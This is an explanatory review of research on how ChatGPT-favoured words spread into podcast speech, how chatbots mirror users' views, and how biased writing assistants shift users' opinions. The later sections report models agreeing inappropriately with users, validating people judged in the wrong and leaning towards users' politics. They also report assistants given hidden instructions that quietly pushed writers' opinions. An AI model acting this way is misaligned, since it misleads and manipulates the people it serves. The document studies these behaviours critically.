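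The team started with 1,407,131 English-language episodes from 2017 onwards. They used software to identify who was speaking when in a ten-minute stretch from the middle of each episode. They kept only episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges in that stretch, which removed monologues.

Two people can also read a script aloud, so a second filter kept only episodes that sounded unplanned. Three assistants who didn't know the study's purpose rated clips from 399 episodes. They listened for filler words, hesitations, repetitions and corrections, and treated five or more in 30 seconds as a sign of spontaneity. A classifier then learned to predict their ratings from the audio, with about 90% accuracy on episodes it had not seen. Filtering left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of audio.

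The researchers transcribed every episode with the same speech-recognition model. Ready-made transcripts would have been risky. The team had noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. For each word, the researchers calculated the share of each month's episodes that contained it. They used a language model to discard irrelevant meanings, such as the "Swift" in "Taylor Swift".

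### Estimating what would have happened without ChatGPT

If a word was already becoming more common before ChatGPT's release, comparing its use before and after would be misleading. Yakura and colleagues therefore estimated how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT. Each estimate, called a synthetic control, combines the usage of other words ("donors") that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.

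The invented example below shows how many episodes per 1,000 contain each word. Before the release, neither donor word alone matches the target word, but the average of the two matches it exactly.

| | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Donor B | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Synthetic control (half A, half B) | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
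| Target word | 20 | 22 | 24 | 39 |

The target word rose 63%, from 24 to 39. But the blend suggests it would have reached 26 anyway, so the estimated effect is the difference between 26 and 39, or 50%.

The real analysis matched each word over six years of monthly data, using logarithms of the shares. The researchers first removed the 20 words closest in meaning to the target. If ChatGPT led people to say "delve" instead of "explore", the use of "explore" would fall, making it a poor control. From the remaining words, they took the 100 whose past use had most resembled the target's, and a program chose how much weight to give each. The control for "delve" is mostly a blend of "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). These words are unrelated in meaning to "delve", but their combined use had followed the same course as its use.

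A gap could still open by chance, since no blend predicts perfectly. To see how often that happens, the team ran a placebo test. They treated each of the 100 donors as the target, built a control for it and measured how much worse the match became after ChatGPT's release. The match worsened more for "delve" in science and technology podcasts than for any donor. If "delve" were no different from the donors, it would have had a 1 in 101 chance of ranking first, so the *p*-value is 0.01, the lowest this test can give.

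The choice of donors made little difference to the broad result. The gap remained when the team dropped the filters on meaning and ChatGPT's preferences (*p* = 0.05), weighted the donors by a simpler rule (*p* = 0.04), or kept every meaning of each word (*p* = 0.01).

### Which words rose, and where

The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its control in two periods, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first period is 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the second is November 2025 to April 2026.

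| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Latest six months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |

Only the science and technology podcasts show a clear rise. The estimates for education and business are also sizeable but much less certain, and the general sample and sports show no clear change. This pattern fits the idea that the word spread outwards from people who read a lot of AI-written text. But the sports interval is wide enough to include a rise nearly as large as the one in science and technology.

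"Delve" could be a special case, so the team ran the analysis on 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts. Among the 1% of words that ChatGPT favours most (those with the highest GPT scores), 28 of 36 rose in use relative to their controls and 8 fell. The rise was statistically credible for 13 words, including "boast", "meticulous", "showcase" and "intricacies", and the fall was credible for two. The average rise was more than twice the upper limit of the results when the team shuffled the GPT scores among the words, and it was nearly as large without "delve". It shrank steadily as the team added words that ChatGPT favours less.

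The typical change was modest. On average, use of the 36 words grew about 7% a year faster than use of their controls, or about 11% over 18 months. The team reports that the median word peaked at about 50% above its control, but a word's peak is by definition higher than its usual level.

One of the words that speakers used less was "underscore", even though it was spreading rapidly in scientific articles over the same period. So a word can spread in AI-assisted writing without entering speech. Speakers' use of the 1% of words that ChatGPT is most likely to remove hardly changed.

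The researchers also tested whether the change began with ChatGPT by treating other months as the release date. For 28 earlier dates, the 36 words showed almost no extra growth on average. Extra growth appeared only once the test reached the real launch, and it was strongest for a start date of September 2023. This is good evidence against a steady trend that began years before, but the reported *p*-value of 0.034 overstates its strength, because each test covered 18 months and tests of neighbouring dates shared most of their data. The result places the change in roughly 2023 but does not tie it to one event that year.

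### Why "delve" fell again

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" went from 44% above its control to 15% below it. The intervals for these two estimates don't overlap, so the fall is well supported. The evidence that people now say "delve" less than they would have without ChatGPT is weaker. That shortfall is statistically clear only in the general sample, and only barely (*p* = 0.05).

One explanation is that OpenAI changed its models. In May 2024, at about the time "delve" peaked, GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-4o still overused the word, but much less. If 1 in 1,000 preprint abstracts originally contained "delve", the team's figures imply that about 28% would contain it after GPT-3.5 revised them, and about 4% after GPT-4o did. Many users would therefore have started seeing the word less often. This explanation is consistent with evidence from scientific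 writing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that AI-favoured words in papers rise and fall as models develop.

The other explanation is that speakers began to avoid a word that made them sound like a chatbot. Timing doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because *Human-LLM Coevolution* linked the decline of such words in preprint abstracts to publicity about them, and that decline began only weeks before GPT-4o came out. Yakura and colleagues think both contributed.

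Other details give some support to the idea that speakers are avoiding "delve". If people used it less only because they saw it less often, their use should fall towards its old level but not below it. Avoidance could push it lower, because people who had always said "delve" might drop it too. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" also stayed above their controls in the science and technology podcasts, although GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the marked words. These three are less notorious than "delve", so speakers had less reason to drop them. But GPT-5 had been out for only about eight months when the data ended, and speakers may take longer than that to change their habits.

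"Delve" also fell by a similar amount in every group. Between the two periods in the table, it lost 33% to 47% relative to its control, even in sports, where it had never clearly risen. Speakers who were only dropping a word they had borrowed from ChatGPT would not produce that pattern. Widespread avoidance of the word might explain it, and so might a fault in the controls, which by 2026 were predicting more than three years beyond the data used to build them. If the donor words became more common for unrelated reasons, "delve" would seem to fall in every group.

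The two explanations have different implications for the claim that chatbot words become entrenched. If speakers dropped "delve" simply because they came across it less, the word was not deeply entrenched, but if they avoid it on purpose, it may still come to mind as easily as before.

### A second study of podcasts

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied a much smaller set of podcasts with a simpler method. They chose 17 science and technology podcasts that are popular in the United States, such as *Radiolab* and Lex Fridman's interviews, after listening to a sample episode of each candidate to check that the speech was unscripted. From each podcast they took equal numbers of episodes from before 2022 and from 2023 to 2025, for a total of 1,326 episodes and 22.1 million words.

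They searched for 34 words whose use in scientific writing had changed sharply since ChatGPT's release. Only 20 occurred in the podcasts, and "underscore" did not. Of those 20 words, 14 became more common and six became less common. Five of the rises were statistically significant ("surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant"), as were two of the falls ("realm" and "crucial").

As a baseline, the researchers counted synonyms of the AI-associated words, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". Of the 87 synonyms that occurred, 42 rose and 45 fell. In the published averages, the AI-associated words rose by about 23% and the synonyms by about 3%. These averages appear to compare raw counts, although the later transcripts contain about 6% more words. With the extra words accounted for, the AI-associated words rose by about 16%, which is still statistically significant, and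 the synonyms fell by about 3%.

The table shows some of the words the two studies have in common. Yakura and colleagues found a credible rise for all of them.

| Word | Uses per million words before 2022 | Uses per million words after 2022 | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | +141% | yes |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | +140% | yes |
| meticulous | 0.5 | 1.0 | +126% | no |
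| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | +47% | no |
| showcase | 1.4 | 1.5 | +6% | no |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | −25% | yes |
| groundbreaking | 3.2 | 1.9 | −41% | no |

Anderson and colleagues report no statistically significant rise in "delve", but their estimated increase of 47% is almost the same as the Berlin team's 44%. They found only about 32 uses before 2022 and 50 afterwards, so the true change could be anything from a slight fall to more than a doubling. Their later period also runs into 2025, when "delve" was already declining, so their estimate averages the peak with part of the decline.

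"Crucial" is harder to reconcile. It occurred about 208 times before 2022 and 167 times afterwards, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. Differences in what the two studies measure may explain some of the conflict. Anderson and colleagues counted every use, so a host who says "crucial" constantly affects their figures greatly. Yakura and colleagues counted each episode once. They also measured words against a control, so a word could become less common and still count as rising if its control fell further.

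The mix of podcasts can also affect the results. For each podcast, Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from the two periods, but not equal numbers of words. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, because the later episodes were longer. If he and his guests seldom say "crucial", the word's overall rate would fall even if no speaker had started using it less. The Berlin collection is far less exposed to this problem. Its transcripts came from about 38,000 podcasts, each of which supplied less than 0.5% of the episodes. The rise was almost unchanged when the ten podcasts that used "delve" most were removed.

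### Other explanations for the rise

Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the changes they found. Many AI-associated words were already spreading in writing, and their use may have begun to grow rapidly without AI, as happened with "awesome" and "touch base". The Berlin analysis makes a purely natural trend less likely, because its controls account for earlier growth and the extra growth was greatest among the words ChatGPT most prefers. It would also be an unusual coincidence if so many unrelated words came into fashion in about the same year.

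Changes in what people talk about could explain the rise of some words better than others. In the Berlin podcasts, "pandemic" and "vaccine" fell sharply after 2022, while "GPU" (a type of computer chip) and "Python" (a programming language) rose. Anderson and colleagues suspect that "align" rose because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. "Surpass" might have risen for a similar reason, since people on podcasts about AI often discuss whether machines will surpass humans. It is harder to think of a topic that would make people say "delve", "boast" or "meticulous".

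Topics can also affect the control words. "Dose" makes up 20% of the control for "delve", and people may have said it less as talk of vaccines faded. That would lower the control and make the rise in "delve" look too large. But even if use of "dose" had halved, the control would have fallen by only about 13%, and "delve" would still have been about 26% above it.

ChatGPT may also have influenced the control words directly. Yakura and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing words that ChatGPT neither adds nor removes when it edits a text, but they can't rule it out. If ChatGPT made the control words more common too, the analysis would underestimate its effect on "delve", and if it made them rarer, the analysis would overestimate it.

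Scripted passages are probably the most serious remaining problem. The filters checked only the middle of each episode, which the team chose partly to avoid introductions and closing remarks. But the episodes average about 54 minutes, so the word counts evidently cover whole episodes. A host might read an introduction written by ChatGPT, promising to "delve into" a topic, and then chat spontaneously for an hour. The episode would pass the filters, and the scripted "delve" would count as spontaneous speech.

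A small number of such introductions could produce the whole effect. If "delve" normally occurs in 2% of episodes, a 44% rise means about 9 extra episodes in every 1,000. Advertisements read out by the host could add more uses of the word. Anderson and colleagues mention scripted promotions and prepared questions in the podcasts they studied, and argue that these make up only a small part of each episode. But because the word is so rare, a small part may be enough to explain the rise.

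The Berlin team could test this with its existing transcripts by counting words only in the middle section that the filters checked. If "delve" and the other words rose there too, scripted introductions could not explain the increase, though the team would still need to remove mid-episode advertisements. Until someone does this, the podcasts are good evidence that AI-associated words became more common in what people say aloud, but weaker evidence that people were choosing them unprompted.

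### How the words reach speakers

Neither podcast study recorded whether the speakers used chatbots. The Berlin analysis estimates the combined effect of ChatGPT's release through all routes, including conversations with ChatGPT, articles and emails written with it, and other people who had picked up its words. The picture-guessing experiment shows that people can pick up a word from direct conversation for at least a few minutes, but it doesn't show how much of the change in podcasts happened that way.

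Chatbots' indirect influence on language could be considerable. The linguist Emily Bender told *The Atlantic* that even people who don't use AI can end up repeating its language, because so much of the text they read now comes from it (Fortune, 2025). Geng and colleagues expect some papers to sound AI-written only because their authors have read so many AI-written papers.

Yakura and colleagues illustrate the idea with a computer simulation of 2,000 speakers who copy words from their neighbours. When they added a source that always used one word and was in contact with up to 10% of the speakers, the word also spread to people who had no contact with the source. An ordinary speaker who also always used the word, but was in contact with only six others, had much less effect. The simulation shows how a chatbot could influence people who never use it, but not how often this happens, because the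 researchers chose the copying rules.

Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) describes professionals who hear chatbot-style compliments and stock phrases in their own speech and give colleagues terse, prompt-like instructions. Yakura told Worldcrunch that the research began partly with embarrassment at using AI words in conversation. These are anecdotes, and people who have read about AI-associated words may be noticing ones they have always used. But the anecdotes point to habits that word counts miss, such as praising every question or speaking in commands, because these need not involve rare words.

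To separate the routes, researchers would need to follow the same speakers for years and record both what they say and how much AI-written text they come across. Anderson and colleagues think only such a study could support a strong causal claim, and they expect it to be extremely difficult. A smaller study could compare recordings of people who started using a chatbot at different times, to see whether their speech changed when they started or when everyone else's did.

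### Other languages

Both podcast studies cover only English, and no comparable study of speech in another language seems to exist. The nearest evidence comes from news writing. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT-4.1 model complete sentences from news articles that predate ChatGPT, compared its endings with the originals, and listed the 20 words it most overused in each language. Many of these words had similar meanings, and verbs such as "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused in 24 of the 34 languages.

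Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the 20 words became more common in the news in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their use rose by 15% on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. Use of the 20 words rose by 71% in German and 26% in English, but fell by 30% in Japanese and 22% in Korean. Juzek suspects some of these differences arose because the mix of news sources changed from year to year.

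The way people use a model can affect how much of its vocabulary appears in their writing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes an earlier study that found a sharp rise in AI-associated words in English abstracts but only a modest one in Korean abstracts. Authors may have written the Korean versions themselves and had a model translate them into English. Korean verbs also take many different endings, so one word's uses can be split among several forms, which can hide an increase.

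Writers of news articles and abstracts, too, may have pasted the words in from chatbots. German podcasts would be a good place to check whether people have also started saying them, since AI-associated words have spread further in German news than in English news. If people have taken up the words themselves, German speakers should be using the German equivalents of "emphasise" and "innovative" more often, not just borrowing "delve" from English.

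## Do chatbots take on the opinions and values of their users?

Chatbots often adjust what they say to suit the user, and some do this much more when they have a profile of that user. But most of the measured change is reassurance, which is weak evidence that a chatbot has taken on the user's values.

Suppose a landlord who opposes rent control asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot could agree that rent control always makes housing scarcer, flatter the landlord by calling the question unusually perceptive, or explain the whole policy from a landlord's point of view without endorsing any claim or praising anyone. Each of these can be sycophancy if it goes too far. Agreeing with the landlord and adopting the landlord's viewpoint are also forms of attitudinal convergence, in which one party's opinions, values or self-description move towards the other's. Flattery need not be, since a chatbot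 can praise people without repeating their views.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim or fails to challenge it when the context calls for correction or qualification.

### How training can reward agreement

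Training a model on people's judgements of which answer is better can reward all three behaviours without any rater intending it. Raters may judge an answer to be more accurate if it confirms what they already believe. They may also prefer an answer that contains praise because it is pleasant to read, and an explanation may seem clearer or fairer to them if it uses their own political terms.

People seem to enjoy chatbots that agree with them. The blogger Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use the chatbot again than those whose chatbot challenged them, but felt they had learned less.

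In actual training data, the preference for agreement is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers in three collections of human comparisons. In one, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much raters reward sycophancy depends heavily on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

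In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that human ratings are not the main cause. They tested three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, and another measured how often it validated people who asked for advice. In a third, users described their background and beliefs, then asked the model to choose between two positions. The table shows how often each model chose the user's side in the third test, where 50% would be neutral.

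| Model | Pretraining only | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

On all three tests, models scored at least 92% as high before preference training as they did afterwards. For the opinion test, that figure understates the importance of the later stages, because even a neutral model would score 50%. Tülu 3's score rose by 21.4 points after pretraining, and a third of that rise came from preference training. More than half of OLMo 3's rise came from a still later stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

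Human approval can't explain why the pretrained models chose the user's side over 70% of the time. They may have been continuing the opinions in a text, as they continue its style. Validation in the advice test, by contrast, rose most when the models learned from example answers. But many of those examples came from other models that had learned from human preferences, so human approval may have had an indirect effect.

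Developers also use AI models as judges, which can cause the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rules for 20 admirable-sounding values. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on such rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, versus 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The team had picked values likely to have bad effects, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects.

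### Two weeks of real use

A model can mirror a user's views only if its input contains clues to them. Memory features supply these clues by saving details from earlier conversations and adding them to the model's input in later ones. For example, when a user asks a neutral question about taxes, the model might also receive a note that the user runs a small shop and distrusts the government.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such information with 38 students at American colleges. Seventeen described themselves as liberal, 10 as moderate and 11 as conservative. For two weeks, they asked everyday questions of a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini, which kept everything each student wrote in one continuous conversation. On average, each student sent 90 messages over 10 different days.

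The researchers then gave models new requests, with and without these histories. For the advice test, they took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the posts as situations any student might face, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

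Five models answered in at most 75 words, with either no history, a student's full conversation, or a memory profile condensed from that conversation. GPT-4o classified an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, its classifications matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The table shows changes in percentage points.

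| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault in 30% of cases without a memory profile and in about 75% with one. The rates were already high without a profile. Jain and colleagues adapted their test from work by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises a later study by Cheng's team, in which people endorsed the behaviour of someone seeking advice 39% of the time, and 11 models did so 49 percentage points more often.

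The exact size of the changes is uncertain. The regression includes separate adjustments for men and for liberals, so the figures in the table strictly describe only the eight of 38 participants who were neither. None of the adjustments was statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss real differences between groups.

It is also unclear why a short profile had a larger effect than the conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise. Giving models the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help separate the instruction's effect from the profile's. Some of the effect didn't depend on the user. When the researchers substituted unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length, sycophantic answers still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama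 4 Scout. Llama's results are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish in response to many long histories, which the researchers had to exclude.

This part of the study measured reassurance, not the adoption of opinions. The students had not written the scenarios or said what they thought of them, so a model that found no fault was not repeating a student's view.

### Mirroring a user's politics

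The study's other test came closer to measuring a change of viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained one policy the American government could adopt on topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes. The students saw two explanations from the same model side by side, one written with their conversation history and one without. They rated each from 1 (very dissimilar to their own political views) to 4 (very similar).

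On average, the history made no significant difference. Claude's explanations moved 0.18 points closer to the students' views, and GPT-4.1 Mini's moved 0.04 points further away.

The researchers had also asked both models to guess each student's politics from the conversation, and the students rated the guesses from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate). A model that declined to guess scored 0. GPT-4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%. For each one-point rise in the accuracy rating, explanations written with the history were closer to the student's views by 0.20 points with Claude and 0.12 with GPT-4.1 Mini. When a guess was very accurate, the explanations were therefore closer than when the model made no guess, by about 0.4 points on the four-point scale with Claude and 0.24 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

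Jain and colleagues conclude that viewpoint mirroring rises only when a model can infer the user's views correctly. This is plausible, since a model can't deliberately match politics it has no evidence of. But the published equation lets accuracy affect only the ratings of explanations written with the history. Students who gave high marks to both the model's guess about their views and every explanation would produce the same pattern, even if the history changed nothing. So would students whose politics happened to match what the model usually writes, though the researchers did adjust for whether students were liberal. A better test would check whether the difference between each student's ratings with and without the history grows with accuracy.

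### What a profile adds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested profiles on a larger scale, giving 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users. The claims in the messages ranged from false to merely unverifiable. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Another user's profile had little effect, which suggests that the content of a profile matters as well as its presence.

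The profile had a weaker effect when a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding separated it from the message, raising inappropriate agreement by only 2.4 points. That technical conversation on its own slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, unlike the unrelated text in Jain's experiment. A long personal conversation without a profile raised such agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation belonged to a different invented user. A chatty, personal conversation may therefore encourage agreement even when it reveals nothing about the person asking.

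The tone of a single message mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. This resembles accommodation in the everyday sense, in which people soften their objections for someone who won't welcome them.

Memory systems may also change the information they store. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models given the earlier chat itself, and that much of the increase came from the step of extracting memories. One possible reason is that a summary such as "believes the landlord is cheating" leaves out the doubts the chatbot raised. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether models are swayed by a user's opinion that is stored in memory and may not appear in the current message.

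Memory also makes it harder to distinguish an opinion a chatbot states from one it holds. A chatbot with memory may agree with the same user in every new conversation while giving everyone else its usual answer. The model itself hasn't changed, but for that user the shift can last as long as a change of mind would.

### Shared values

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is a study by Anthropic of the values expressed in real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement as well as facts. Most involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations and labelled the values that shaped Claude's replies, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries", and the values that users stated outright. The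 models also classified how far Claude supported or resisted the user's values.

When Claude supported the user's values, it expressed one of the same values in 20.1% of cases. It did so in 15.3% of cases when it acknowledged the user's concern but suggested another way of looking at it, 9.2% when it resisted mildly, and 1.2% when it resisted strongly. Claude resisted strongly in 3% of conversations, usually when users wanted harmful or explicit content.

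Part of this difference follows from the definitions. Strong resistance meant promoting opposing values or refusing a request, so such a reply would rarely contain the user's own values. For supportive replies, the labelling model was instructed to look for places where Claude endorsed the user's values or helped the user achieve them, so a reply could count as both supportive and mirroring for the same reason.

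A shared value can also come from the task. In one WildChat conversation, labelled with the same instructions, a user asks for shorter titles for artificial cakes and other products in an online shop. The labels for both sides include "efficiency" and "clarity", though all the chatbot did was shorten some titles. The values that Claude mirrored most often are similarly businesslike. Claude expressed "professionalism" in 69.1% of the conversations where users did, and "academic integrity" in 60.5%. Any competent assistant will reply professionally to someone who wants a professional cover letter, whatever its values.

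Claude expressed professionalism in 22.9% of all the conversations, so some of its values would match the user's even without any influence. Comparing each user's values with Claude's replies to other people doing the same task would show how much similarity to expect, as the random turns do in studies of style. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the user or Claude had expressed a value first, and they leave open whether the mirroring was appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. A more direct test would give Claude the same request for career advice from users who value security and users who value adventure. If its account of the job market changed along with its recommendation, the user's values would have affected its factual claims as well as the choice of goal.

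### Is mirroring a fault?

Some mirroring makes a chatbot more useful. A Muslim user who asks how to pay for a house may want options that avoid interest, and a chatbot would not be more honest if it kept suggesting ordinary mortgages. Chatbots also serve people who disagree deeply about religion, family and politics. A model that never adapted would answer all of them from its default viewpoint, which suits some much better than others. Jain and colleagues accept that removing sycophancy altogether could damage personalisation and empathy that users value. They suggest that some viewpoint mirroring may help in personal advice but be inappropriate in political discussion.

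The main objection is that mirroring hides disagreement. A user who reads "I agree" can discount it, but nothing stands out in an explanation built on the user's own assumptions, and the user never sees the answers other people get. Two neighbours with opposite politics could ask the same question and both conclude that an impartial source supports them. On this view, respect for pluralism requires people to know that others reasonably disagree, which they won't learn if they hear only their own side. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who hand their thinking over to a chatbot may end up in an echo chamber, but says there are many ways to personalise a model without making it too agreeable.

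A chatbot can handle many cases by separating a user's goals from their claims. A user's wish to avoid interest should change which ways of buying a house the chatbot suggests, but not its estimate of what the user can afford. Contested moral and religious questions are harder because there is no agreed answer to check a reply against. In another WildChat conversation that Huang and colleagues labelled, a user insists that currency trading is forbidden in Islam and asks for a trustworthy text, apparently to say so. The chatbot replies that scholars disagree and recommends consulting one, but it doesn't write the text. It could have written the case for prohibition and added that some scholars reject it.

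### Newer models and what developers do

The effect of a matching profile varies widely between models. In the October 2026 results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in the older GPT-4o Mini. A model can therefore use a profile without becoming much more sycophantic. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.9%. These figures don't show how often today's chatbots mirror real people, because the users were invented and even the newest models tested, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are behind the leading models of late 2026.

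Developers now treat sycophancy as a defect to measure before release. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of it. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Training a model to agree less can apparently make it discourage people who deserved encouragement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. That is only indirect evidence about mirroring, since a model could be even-handed when a user's politics are unknown and still lean towards the views of a user who has stated them.

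Other remedies change the model's instructions or input rather than the model itself. Lee reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which telling chatbots not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile when a request calls for factual correction. Jain and colleagues propose showing users which remembered details shaped an answer and letting them turn personalisation down. They also suggest having software generate a second answer without the user's history and compare the two. If the chatbot criticises the user's behaviour only in the second answer, the software could warn the user or show both.

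## Do users take on the framings and opinions of chatbots?

When researchers tell an AI system to take a side, people's stated opinions move towards that side. The shift is usually modest, and part of it can last for months. There is much less evidence about ordinary chatbots, which may have leanings but have no instruction to promote them.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant that completes people's sentences may affect what they think by changing what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. For about half of these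 writers, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the rest, that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would support its side. Some paid participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and posts written in under 160 seconds shifted most towards the assistant's side. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who spent four to six minutes on a post leaned towards that side.

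Later in the session, participants answered a survey about social media. Of those who wrote with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The posts themselves shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much as the survey answers.

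Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed them to it. Random assignment largely makes up for this when comparing groups. At the end, they asked participants what they had thought before the task, and the assistant had shifted even those answers by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, or adjusted both answers to fit what they had just written.

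Few participants noticed the bias. Of those who probably agreed with the assistant already, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. Only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Two larger tests

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5,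 all favouring the tests. Another read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a third had no help.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Giving people a list of the AI's arguments had a weaker effect. The people given the list also wrote an essay, so the difference suggests that the arguments have more influence when they appear during writing.

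The comparison doesn't show exactly why the suggestions and the list had different effects. The suggestions came later than the list, continued the writer's own sentences and kept reappearing, so they may have been fresher in people's minds when they took the survey. A closer comparison would display the same suggestions at the same moments in a side panel, where writers could read them but not insert them.

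About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too, which would mean that people can be influenced by suggestions they reject. Williams-Ceci is less clear, saying that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which might mean only that the average still moved with them included. If they did shift as a group, the result is fairly convincing, because they probably started out further from the assistant's view than the average participant. In the 2023 experiment, the people who accepted fewer suggestions tended to be those who disagreed with them.

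The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some received suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned left or right depending on the topic, and their opinions moved in that direction, while the opinions of people who wrote unaided didn't move.

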